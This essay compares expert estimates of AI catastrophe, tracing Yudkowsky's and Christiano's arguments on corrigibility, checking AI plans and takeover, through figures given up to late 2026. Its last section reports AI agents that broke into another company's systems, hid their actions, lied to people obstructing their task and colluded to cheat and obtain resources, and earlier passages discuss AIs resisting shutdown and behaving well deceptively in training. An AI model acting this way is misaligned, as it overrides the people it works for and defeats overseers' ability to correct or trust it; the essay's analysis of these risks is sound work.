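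Developers might settle for corrigibility, meaning the AI lets people correct it or shut it down even if its goals are wrong. Yudkowsky objected that almost any goal gives an AI a reason to resist shutdown, because it cannot achieve the goal once it is shut down. MIRI had tried and failed to find a formula for an agent that would let people shut it down but not try to make them do so. Yudkowsky compared training a general reasoner to be corrigible with training a system that has learned arithmetic to answer that 222 + 222 = 555. The exception might hold on the training problems but would probably fail on new ones.

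Finally, people might check the AI's plans before acting on them. Yudkowsky replied that a plan that people could not have devised will depend on facts they don't know. Someone in the 13th century could study the design of an air conditioner and still not see why the air comes out cold. He did not expect tools for reading an AI's thoughts to fix this, because training an AI against a detector of bad thoughts would improve some of its thoughts but leave some bad ones that are harder to detect.

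Humanity needs only one of these five ways out to work: not building AGI, using a weak one, training good goals into it, keeping it correctable, or checking its work. If someone is 80% sure that each will fail and treats the failures as independent, the probability that all five fail is only 33%. It rises to 77% if they are 95% sure of each, and to 95% if they are 99% sure. As with Carlsmith's premises, the failures are not really independent, because Yudkowsky thinks that the same general reasoning ability makes an AI useful, hard to correct and hard to check. This raises the probability that all five fail, but never above the probability of the least likely failure. Near-certainty of extinction therefore requires near-certainty that each way out will fail, and a critic can reject that conclusion without showing that any of them would work.

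### How much Christiano grants

Christiano replied the same month in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), which lists 19 points of agreement and 27 of disagreement. He thinks there is a good chance that AI systems will deliberately and permanently take power from humanity, possibly in an abrupt coup. He expects the world to become unrecognizable within years, rather than decades, of AI having a large impact, and perhaps within months. He thinks there may be no agreed warning beforehand. In 2019 he put the odds that humanity would rise to such a challenge at 50-50, but the coronavirus pandemic made him less confident.

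He also grants much of the technical case. He doubts that anyone could write a reward that an arbitrarily clever AI could safely maximize. He agrees that training an AI on a reward does not generally make it want that reward, and that at some level of ability, AIs with very different motives would all behave well in training to keep their influence. He thinks an AI will learn how the world works more reliably than it will learn to be nice, and that no plan then available was very likely to work without a lot of revision.

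Christiano's concessions are enough to justify serious alarm. He disagrees with Yudkowsky about whether people can find and fix the problems in time, and he warns that he mostly states his disagreements without argument.

### Learning before the critical try

Christiano accepts that there will be a first critical try but argues that people can learn a great deal before it. He says researchers have small models of alignment failures, tests that their tools for understanding AI cannot yet pass, and unanswered theoretical questions, so they can do ordinary research and see what works. But companies can build valuable products without solving alignment, so nothing forces them to solve it. He thinks this makes the institutional problem vastly harder but has a much smaller effect on the scientific one.

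Christiano is a little unfair when he says that Yudkowsky often confuses having one critical try with being unable to learn beforehand. Yudkowsky writes in the list that people can learn from weaker systems, but claims that they will miss too much. He guesses that around half of the alignment problems of superintelligence would appear only after AI systems begin to behave well deceptively. Christiano answers that researchers can study deception in advance and, if they solve it, can then study whatever comes next. Yudkowsky had considered producing problems early on purpose, but doubted that researchers would foresee all the important ones and produce them in a form that led to lasting solutions. Neither gives evidence for how many problems researchers would miss.

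Christiano's shorter objection concerns training. Yudkowsky describes a drastic change from low to high intelligence, but Christiano says the foreseeable ways of building AI don't require one, because developers can keep training as ability gradually rises. He gives little argument for this, but it has held up fairly well. In *reevaluating agi ruin in 2026* (2026), the blogger lc, who is not an alignment researcher, compared both documents with four years of AI progress. He judged that Christiano's views had held up better, including his expectation that developers would train AI on small tasks with quick feedback and combine the results in large projects with people.

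Gradual training makes each step smaller, but at some point an AI will still have its first real chance of taking over, and a small gain in ability may be enough to give it that chance. One commenter under lc's post imagined safety methods that seem to work on several versions in a row and then fail on a slightly more capable one. Four years of small steps cannot rule this out, because none of them has yet given an AI a real chance of taking over.

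Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on alignment theory, reviewed Christiano's reply in December 2023 and was mostly critical of it. She agreed that experiments are valuable, but thought researchers lacked the theory needed to extend the results to stronger systems. Nobody understood why deep learning generalizes as it does, so a method could pass its tests and still fail unexpectedly. Kosoy described Yudkowsky's side as more inclined to solve problems on paper first. Yudkowsky rejected this description of himself in a comment, saying that he expected paper solutions to fail too and wanted humanity to back off and augment human intelligence before continuing.

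### Breeding and natural selection

Christiano calls natural selection a weak analogy for AI training because developers can deliberately shape what they train. He thinks animal breeding is a better one. If humans were bred for friendliness and corrigibility, he thinks they would quite likely be friendly and corrigible across the present range of human behavior. If the smartest of the friendly humans kept running the breeding program carefully, it might break down only far beyond present human ability.

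Kosoy replied that people might learn to game the breeders' tests. She also noted that friendly humans already exist, while aligned superhuman AI does not, so breeders would start with a large advantage. Her second point limits what the thought experiment can show, as does the fact that nobody has run such a breeding program. But the thought experiment weakens Yudkowsky's argument from evolution. Natural selection never tested humans for a wish to have descendants and corrected those who lacked it, while AI developers can at least try to do the equivalent. Christiano draws only a tentative conclusion from breeding, which is enough to argue against near-certainty.

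### Can people check what an AI proposes?

Christiano said that checking work is much easier than producing it in almost every field, citing practical experience in research and development but giving no examples. Kosoy agreed that the claim was true and relevant, and that Yudkowsky had failed to acknowledge it, but she doubted that checking could be made foolproof. One of Christiano's hopes was to split a task into small pieces that human overseers could judge separately, which would give an AI less room to manipulate any one overseer. Kosoy thought this suited formal proofs, where each line can be checked on its own, better than ordinary reasoning, where a reader may have to learn a new way of thinking from the whole argument.

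In 2026 lc gave an example supporting Christiano's view that checking work is easier than doing it. He wrote that AI systems had become much better than him at security research, yet he thought he could have understood practically everything they did if they had explained it. This is good evidence about helpful systems, but Yudkowsky was worried about an AI that tries to fool its checkers and succeeds if they miss a single hidden flaw. Checking could be easier than doing the work and still not be reliable enough against such an AI to save humanity.

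### Pivotal acts and help from AI

Christiano's most detailed objection is to pivotal acts. He argues that aligned AI could reduce the danger by speeding up alignment research, by showing convincingly that unaligned AI is dangerous, and by using up the opportunities an unaligned AI would need for explosive growth. None of these has to save the world on its own. He also points out that a company powerful enough to restrict everyone's computers could dictate a new world order, and that governments would see it as a threat to their existence. He thinks ordinary political action is unlikely to succeed, but he gives it a much higher chance than Yudkowsky gives survival overall.

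This is a strong objection to treating one dramatic act as the only route to survival, but it does not show that the slower measures would be enough. Yudkowsky had already dismissed them, arguing that a public that reasons better about AI does not stop a careless developer six months later. Kosoy also disliked the term "pivotal act" and preferred "AI defense system", but she still thought an aligned AI would have to be capable enough to defend against unaligned ones.

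Christiano expects AI to be useful for generating and criticizing ideas well before it can double the pace of AI research. By the time it can double that pace, he thinks it will also greatly speed up alignment research. He admits that this does not solve the problem, but he thinks it defeats the argument that self-improvement would quickly make AI lethal while alignment research made no progress.

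Kosoy doubted that the two kinds of research would speed up together, because success may be easier to define in AI research, which would make it easier to train AI to do it. In the 2026 discussion under lc's post, Oliver Habryka similarly argued that AI had become good at software but remained poor at the conceptual research that alignment needs. Another commenter answered that the best published examples of automated research were in safety, such as finding new attacks on language models. Habryka's side did not consider such work central to aligning a superintelligence, so the disagreement is partly about which research counts as progress on alignment.

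Kosoy also offered a model in which help could arrive too late. Christiano had earlier described AI progress as a curve whose growth rate is proportional to the square of its level:

dx/dt = a·x², so x = 1 / (a(T − t))

Here x is the level of AI ability, t is time, a sets the speed, and x becomes infinite at time T. Kosoy proposed two such curves, one for AI that helps researchers in ordinary ways and one for AI designed to improve itself. Progress follows whichever is higher. Suppose the ordinary curve has a = 1 and T = 20 years, and the other has a = 10 and T = 12 years. They cross after about 11 years. Ability does not jump at that point, but it starts to grow ten times as fast, and the time left before it becomes infinite falls from about nine years to eleven months. The example shows that smooth progress can leave little time to react. Kosoy said she had theoretical reasons to expect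 a second curve but did not give them in the review, so it is hard to say how likely such a curve is.

### How much confidence the arguments justify

Christiano's general complaint is that Yudkowsky raises good considerations and then makes claims "much stronger than anything suggested by actual argument". On corrigibility, for instance, he thinks MIRI's failure to find a formula is little evidence of how hard the problem is, because society had spent very little effort on alignment and MIRI would also fail at most of the problems that established research fields routinely solve. He concludes that nobody knows how hard alignment is. He does recognize serious difficulties. A report by his own Alignment Research Center described at least ten that he considered as serious as the roughly twenty technical ones in Yudkowsky's list, and about half were the same.

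Yudkowsky relies partly on intuitions that he thinks experience supports. Christiano replied that intuitions backed by 20 years of evidence ought to predict at least some things better than other people's intuitions do, and the two had already struggled to find anything to bet on. Christiano also pointed out that Yudkowsky had wrongly predicted that physicists would not find the Higgs boson and that real AI would probably come from a small group rather than a large industry. These errors count against Yudkowsky's general judgment, but they are weak evidence about whether goals learned in training will carry over to a superintelligence.

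Kosoy thought Christiano's reply had missed Yudkowsky's best point about uncertainty. If engineers forget something important about a rocket, it is much more likely to explode than to use less fuel than they planned. When the target is narrow, ignorance lowers the chance of hitting it. She concluded that people should be very worried even without a strong argument that any particular problem will kill them. This is a good answer to people who find uncertainty reassuring, but Christiano is not one of them. The argument supports near-certainty of catastrophe only if the target is very narrow and tests on weaker systems do little to help developers hit it, and he disputes both conditions.

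In August 2022 Victoria Krakovna posted *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments*, which gives the anonymous opinions of eight team members on each point in "A List of Lethalities". According to its summary, they agreed most with nine of the 43 points, disagreed most with four and were most divided on sixteen. They largely agreed that an unaligned superintelligence could easily take over, that training on a goal does not reliably produce an AI with that goal, and that corrigibility goes against consequentialist reasoning. They largely rejected the need for a pivotal act and the claim that a surviving world would already have a plan. They were divided over whether ability generalizes further than alignment, whether many problems appear only above some level of intelligence, and whether people could check any output powerful enough to save the world.

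They often accepted a point as stated but disagreed about how much it added to the risk, and the post says it would have been better to score the two separately. On corrigibility, for example, one member agreed with Yudkowsky's statement but not with his apparent view that everything tends toward pure consequentialism. Another thought developers could avoid building AI that was consequentialist to that degree.

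## How the estimates moved from 2023 to 2026

In 2023 MIRI stopped treating technical research as its main hope, though it did not change its mind about how likely disaster was. Malo Bourgon, who became its chief executive that year, said in January 2024 that alignment researchers were very unlikely to make progress fast enough to prevent extinction. But ChatGPT had got governments and the public talking about the danger, which gave him some hope. MIRI would now put policy and public communication ahead of research, and would press for an international agreement to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI.

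### MIRI's public case

In February 2025, MIRI published *The Problem*, a long statement of its position, on its website. Bensinger and colleagues (2025) write there that if researchers build superintelligence with anything like present methods or understanding, "the expected outcome is human extinction". This estimate is conditional and has no number, since an expected outcome could be 60% or 99% likely. They would not rule out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and they would be moderately surprised if it were still two decades away.

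MIRI argues that AI will not stop at human ability, that a superintelligence will very likely pursue goals, that these will very likely be the wrong goals, and that the result would be lethal. In support of the first claim, MIRI points out that Go programs took about a year to go from never beating the weakest professionals in a match to never losing one to the strongest. Transistors also switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire, and giving an AI ten times as many chips is far easier than evolving a bigger brain, which has to fit through the birth canal. These are good reasons to expect AI to pass human ability, but Christiano already expected that in 2022, so these reasons don't explain why his estimates were lower.

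Yudkowsky and Soares put the conclusion more strongly in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published in September 2025. The Decoder's *If anyone builds it, everyone dies* quotes them as writing that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything remotely like current techniques, "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die". In the New York Times profile *A.I.’s Prophet of Doom Wants to Shut It All Down* (2025), the reporter recalled that Yudkowsky put the chance that AI would kill him at 99.5% when they first met.

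The philosopher William MacAskill argued in a short review that the book moves too quickly from an AI with imperfect goals to an AI that kills everyone. An AI with somewhat wrong goals might, for instance, be cautious and prefer a reliable deal with people to a risky attempt to seize power. He also thought that developers can shape an AI much more precisely than natural selection shaped humans, as Christiano had argued in 2022. The point about deals is a good one for AI systems that might lose a fight with humanity, but it would not reassure Yudkowsky, who is worried about systems that would win.

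Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, who belong to none of the groups compared here, complained in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025) that predictions of AI catastrophe cannot be proved wrong. Christiano made a similar complaint in 2021, when he could not get Yudkowsky to predict much about the years before the catastrophe. The complaint is fair for the claim that everyone will die, because nobody would be alive to confirm it. But some steps in the argument for that claim can be tested on weaker systems, and events in 2026 provided a rough test.

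In October 2026, Nicholas Thompson, who runs The Atlantic, asked Soares on a podcast whether there was more than a 50% chance that humans would be gone in ten years. Soares replied that it looked to him like "more than 50% that we don't have a decade" (Gioino, 2026, *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade*). His 2021 estimate of 77%, which he called too low even then, covered the longer period to 2070, so the new figure is not necessarily a decrease.

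He could still be as sure of the book's argument as he was before. If he thinks a superintelligence built with present methods would have a 95% chance of killing everyone, he would need only about a 53% chance that someone builds one within the decade to reach an overall estimate of 50%. He told Thompson that he did not think the outcome was inevitable, and he wants governments to treat a rogue superintelligence at least as seriously as nuclear weapons. Most of his remaining doubt seems to be about whether and when anyone will build one.

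### What Christiano thought in 2023 and 2026

Christiano published his estimates in April 2023 in a post called *My views on “doom”*. He put the chance that AI takes over at some point at 22%, with 15% for AI that humans build and 7% for a later takeover by AI that other AI has built. He gave a 20% chance that most humans would die within ten years of AI powerful enough to make human labor obsolete, with 11% coming from takeover and 9% from other causes such as war. He gave a 46% chance that humanity would irreversibly damage its future within those ten years, which is the sum of the 22% for takeover, the 9% for deaths from other causes, and 15% for other mistakes, such as creating a permanent dystopia.

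A journalist looking for Christiano's probability of doom could therefore have reported 11%, 20%, 22% or 46%. Christiano warned that these were rough guesses and that he gave different numbers on different days.

He sounded much more alarmed when he gave the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026. By then he had run AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute and, in September, joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, reports that he said the risk of an AI takeover within three years was high. He put the risk at "something like a coin flip" if developers built AI as fast as possible. He hoped governments would slow them down, but thought the risk would be exceptionally high even then.

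So Christiano did give the reported 50%, but as the probability of AI takeover if developers go as fast as they can. By takeover he meant that AI systems would make the decisions that matter on Earth, and that people could no more stop them than one person could stop the US military. He thought it "reasonably likely" that many people would die, but he also described a takeover in which people survive but lose control of their future. Wells's subtitle makes a stronger claim, that AI will probably kill most of us.

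Some readings of his most quoted remark do the same. He said that for most people in the room, the most likely cause of death was an AI accident. A cause can be the most likely one without having a probability above 50%. Cancer, the leading cause of death in Canada, accounts for about a quarter of deaths there, so his remark would be true of a typical listener if AI had about a 20% chance of killing them.

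A week later he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Paul Christiano* (2026), that takeover within a year was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk". He put the risk significantly above 10% if developers moved at full speed and skipped precautions that would slow them down. He gave about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slowed down. He was speaking for himself, not for OpenAI's board.

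Other one-year figures from the same month cover different events. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the safety research group Redwood Research, put "maybe 20%" on AI misalignment making normal life impossible within a year. *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* (Wennerberg, 2026) quotes his statement in full. His estimate covers people being dead, enslaved, or caught up in resulting wars or releases of bioweapons. It is higher than Christiano's 10% partly because it covers more outcomes.

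Christiano has become more worried since 2023. His 10% for a single year is nearly half of the 22% he gave for all time in 2023. His estimate of about 50% is harder to compare with the 22%, because the older figure also included scenarios where developers take care or where powerful AI arrives late.

The coin flip allows a rough comparison with MIRI if we assume that AI has to become superintelligent before it can take over. Christiano would then have to give at least a 50% chance of takeover once superintelligence arrived, even if he were certain it would arrive within three years at full speed. If he thought it had a 75% chance of arriving in that time, he would have to give 67%. Yudkowsky and Soares's equivalent figure is close to 100%. They also expect everyone to die, whereas only half of Christiano's 22% in 2023 was for takeovers in which most people died.

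### Why he became more worried

According to *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026), Christiano said two things had changed his view. AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic had produced hundreds of mathematical results in about a month, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had made a finding about Anthropic. METR had just published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. In *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, Jurkovic (2026) took the assessment as substantial evidence that superintelligence was less than two years away.

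Both concern how soon superintelligence will arrive, rather than how hard it is to align. Christiano now gives much more weight to having time to prepare than he did in 2021, when he said the threat had almost nothing to do with the speed of takeoff. He describes AI going from moderate effects to superhuman ability in a few months and worries that nobody will be able to slow down in time. "We may already be in the regime where our brakes are not good enough," he said in a lecture reported in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026).

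His earlier prediction of a gradual takeoff is also in doubt. He expected world output to double over four years before it first doubled in a single year, and growth is still nowhere near that fast. If superintelligence arrives within a year and quickly transforms the economy, the four-year doubling will not come first. But he thinks there is only a one in three chance of superintelligence arriving that soon, and it might take years to change the economy, so he could still be right.

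He still holds other parts of his 2022 position. He thought then that AI systems with very different motives might all behave well in training, and he now says that models notice when someone is testing them and adjust their behavior. He also still hopes that AI will do much of the work of aligning its successors. According to Patel's summary of the interview, he gives no single current approach better than even odds of controlling superintelligence, and he hopes AI systems will find the solution while they are rapidly improving themselves. In 2022 he used the prospect of such help to argue against near-certain doom. That argument is still fair, but relying on such help is uncomfortable if the improvement takes only a few months.

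Christiano has moved closer to MIRI on what to do. He told Patel that companies should stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect them from theft, which he thought would take at least some months and perhaps a year. Otherwise, he argued, a rival could steal the algorithms and race ahead just when their developer wanted to slow down. He wants an immediate slowdown so that developers will be able to slow down again later, while MIRI wants a halt that lasts until people understand AI far better.

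### Anthropic and Open Philanthropy

Anthropic has been less willing than MIRI to say how hard alignment is. *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) describes a range of scenarios without assigning them probabilities. In the optimistic scenario, existing methods for training models to be helpful and harmless are largely sufficient. In the intermediate one, catastrophe is plausible, but a lot of scientific and engineering work can prevent it. In the pessimistic one, nobody can control an AI much more capable than people, so nobody should build one. Anthropic also noted that a pessimistic world might look like an optimistic one until very powerful systems exist, a concern similar to Yudkowsky's warning about tests on weaker systems.

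Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in a 2023 interview that there was a 10–25% chance of something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization. In September 2025 he put the chance of things going really badly at 25%. The 2023 range was still circulating in September 2026, when Ronacher came across it on Wikipedia (*P(doom)*, 2026). That range also included misuse by people and conflicts between countries, so his figure for AI takeover alone must have been lower.

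Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, gave a narrower estimate in September 2026. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, had resigned and posted that people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Wennerberg reports that Hubinger agreed they believed AI could kill everyone, and put his own probability of that at more than 10% within ten years.

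This is the closest match to Soares's figure from the following month. Both are estimates of the chance that humanity ends within ten years, and neither assumes that superintelligence arrives. But "more than 10%" and "more than 50%" are lower limits, so they don't show exactly how far apart the two men are.

Hubinger had explained part of his reasoning in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025). He considered most current models fairly well aligned but thought the hardest problems were still to come, because people would have to supervise systems smarter than themselves and training on long tasks might reward models for seeking power. He accepts much of MIRI's description of the problem but still works at a company that hopes to solve it.

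Open Philanthropy last gave a useful range in 2023, when it offered prizes for essays that might change its views on AI. It said its panelists put the probability of an existential catastrophe from losing control of AGI between about 5% and about 50%, assuming AGI arrives by 2070. Because the panelists disagreed so widely, no single number fairly represents the organization's view.

People also move between the groups. Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy for Anthropic in November 2025. He wrote at the time that the technology that companies like Anthropic were building had a double-digit probability of destroying humanity's future. That was in line with his estimate of more than 10% from 2022, so a comparison by organization would now count much the same estimate under Anthropic instead of Open Philanthropy.

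### Experts outside these groups

In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that advanced AI would lead to an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction. That median was below most of the estimates safety researchers gave in 2021, although some researchers thought the poll leaned towards alarm.

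Severin Field looked for the beliefs behind such differences in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025). He asked 111 AI experts how familiar they were with ideas from AI safety, which objections they found convincing and how they reacted to arguments about the danger. Their answers fell into two clusters. One group saw AI as a tool that people can control, and the other as an agent that people may be unable to control. Although 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals will tend to seek some of the same things, such as survival and resources.

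The least concerned respondents were also the least familiar with ideas like this. Learning the arguments may have worried the others, or people who were already worried may have sought them out. A survey taken at one time cannot distinguish these explanations. Neither explanation can account for the gap between Yudkowsky and Christiano, who have known each other's arguments for years.

Public estimates of AI risk can depend heavily on deference to other people's views. MIRI quotes Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, giving a 10% chance that AI wipes out humanity in 20 years. It also quotes him saying in April 2024 that he actually thought the existential risk was above 50%, but usually gave a lower number because other people he knew thought the risk was smaller. Some of the agreement among experts may come from the same habit, which would make their estimates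 look more independent than they are.

| Source and date | Event | Period and condition | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano, April 2023 | AI takeover | No time limit | 22% |
| Amodei, 2023 | Catastrophe on the scale of civilization, including misuse | No period given | 10–25% |
| Grace and colleagues, late 2023 | Outcome as bad as extinction | No time limit | 5% (median) |
| MIRI, February 2025 | Extinction | If superintelligence is built with present methods | "Expected outcome" |
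| Hubinger, September 2026 | AI kills all humans | Ten years | Over 10% |
| Soares, October 2026 | Humanity is gone | Ten years | Over 50% |
| Christiano, November 2026 | AI takeover | One year | Nearer 10% than 1% |
| Christiano, November 2026 | AI takeover | Three years, if AI is built as fast as possible | About 50% |

### The agents that broke the rules

In the summer of 2026, AI agents repeatedly acted without permission. In the best-known case, a large group of OpenAI agents broke into another company's systems and often tried to hide what they had done. In a British government test, an agent running on Anthropic's Claude deceived people who stood in the way of its task.

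*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026), a review published a year after the book, presents these events as part of a rapidly worsening situation. It emphasizes that agents worked together to cheat on tasks and to obtain resources and internet access. Soares nevertheless told Thompson that the OpenAI case gave him hope, because the public had seen parts of his argument come true without any known lasting harm. In 2021 he had doubted that there would be many useful warnings.

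Christiano told his Toronto audience that the agent in the British test "ran into humans as an obstacle" and lied in response (Shivaune Field, 2026, *'Sock puppets'*). He connects such behavior with training that rewards a high score rather than real help. Elsewhere in the lectures, he said that recent months had brought roughly what one might expect "shortly before something really bad would happen" (Gibbs, 2026, *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*).

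The incidents support Yudkowsky's 2021 claim that a system good at getting around obstacles will also try to get around people. They are evidence against the hope that AI systems will do what people train them to do. They also support Christiano's expectation that developers would see clumsy failures first, since people caught and stopped these agents. It is much less clear whether the agents had lasting goals of their own or were only trying to do well at their tasks, and the case for extinction depends heavily on what goals later systems will have.

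Most AI systems meanwhile behave well most of the time, but people disagree about how reassuring that is. Erdil, one of the book's critics, debated this with Daniel Kokotajlo, who had put the risk at 65% when he reviewed Carlsmith's report. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), they differed over whether the niceness of current models is good evidence of how vastly more powerful ones would treat people. They were closer on timing than one might expect. Erdil gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself beyond any human expert, before 2029, and Kokotajlo gave more than 50%.

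Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in the models it had in July 2026 as low, which is far more optimistic than its staff's forecasts. The rating covers only existing systems, so Hubinger can accept it and still put more than 10% on extinction within a decade. Yudkowsky could accept it too, because he expects the disaster to come from a much more capable AI.

METR reviewed the rating in October 2026. Its best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than because of their training or safeguards. METR called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. It had also seen examples, withheld from the public version, that made it think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the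 public evidence suggested. If METR is right about why the risk was low, Anthropic has less reason to think the risk is still low as its models become more capable.
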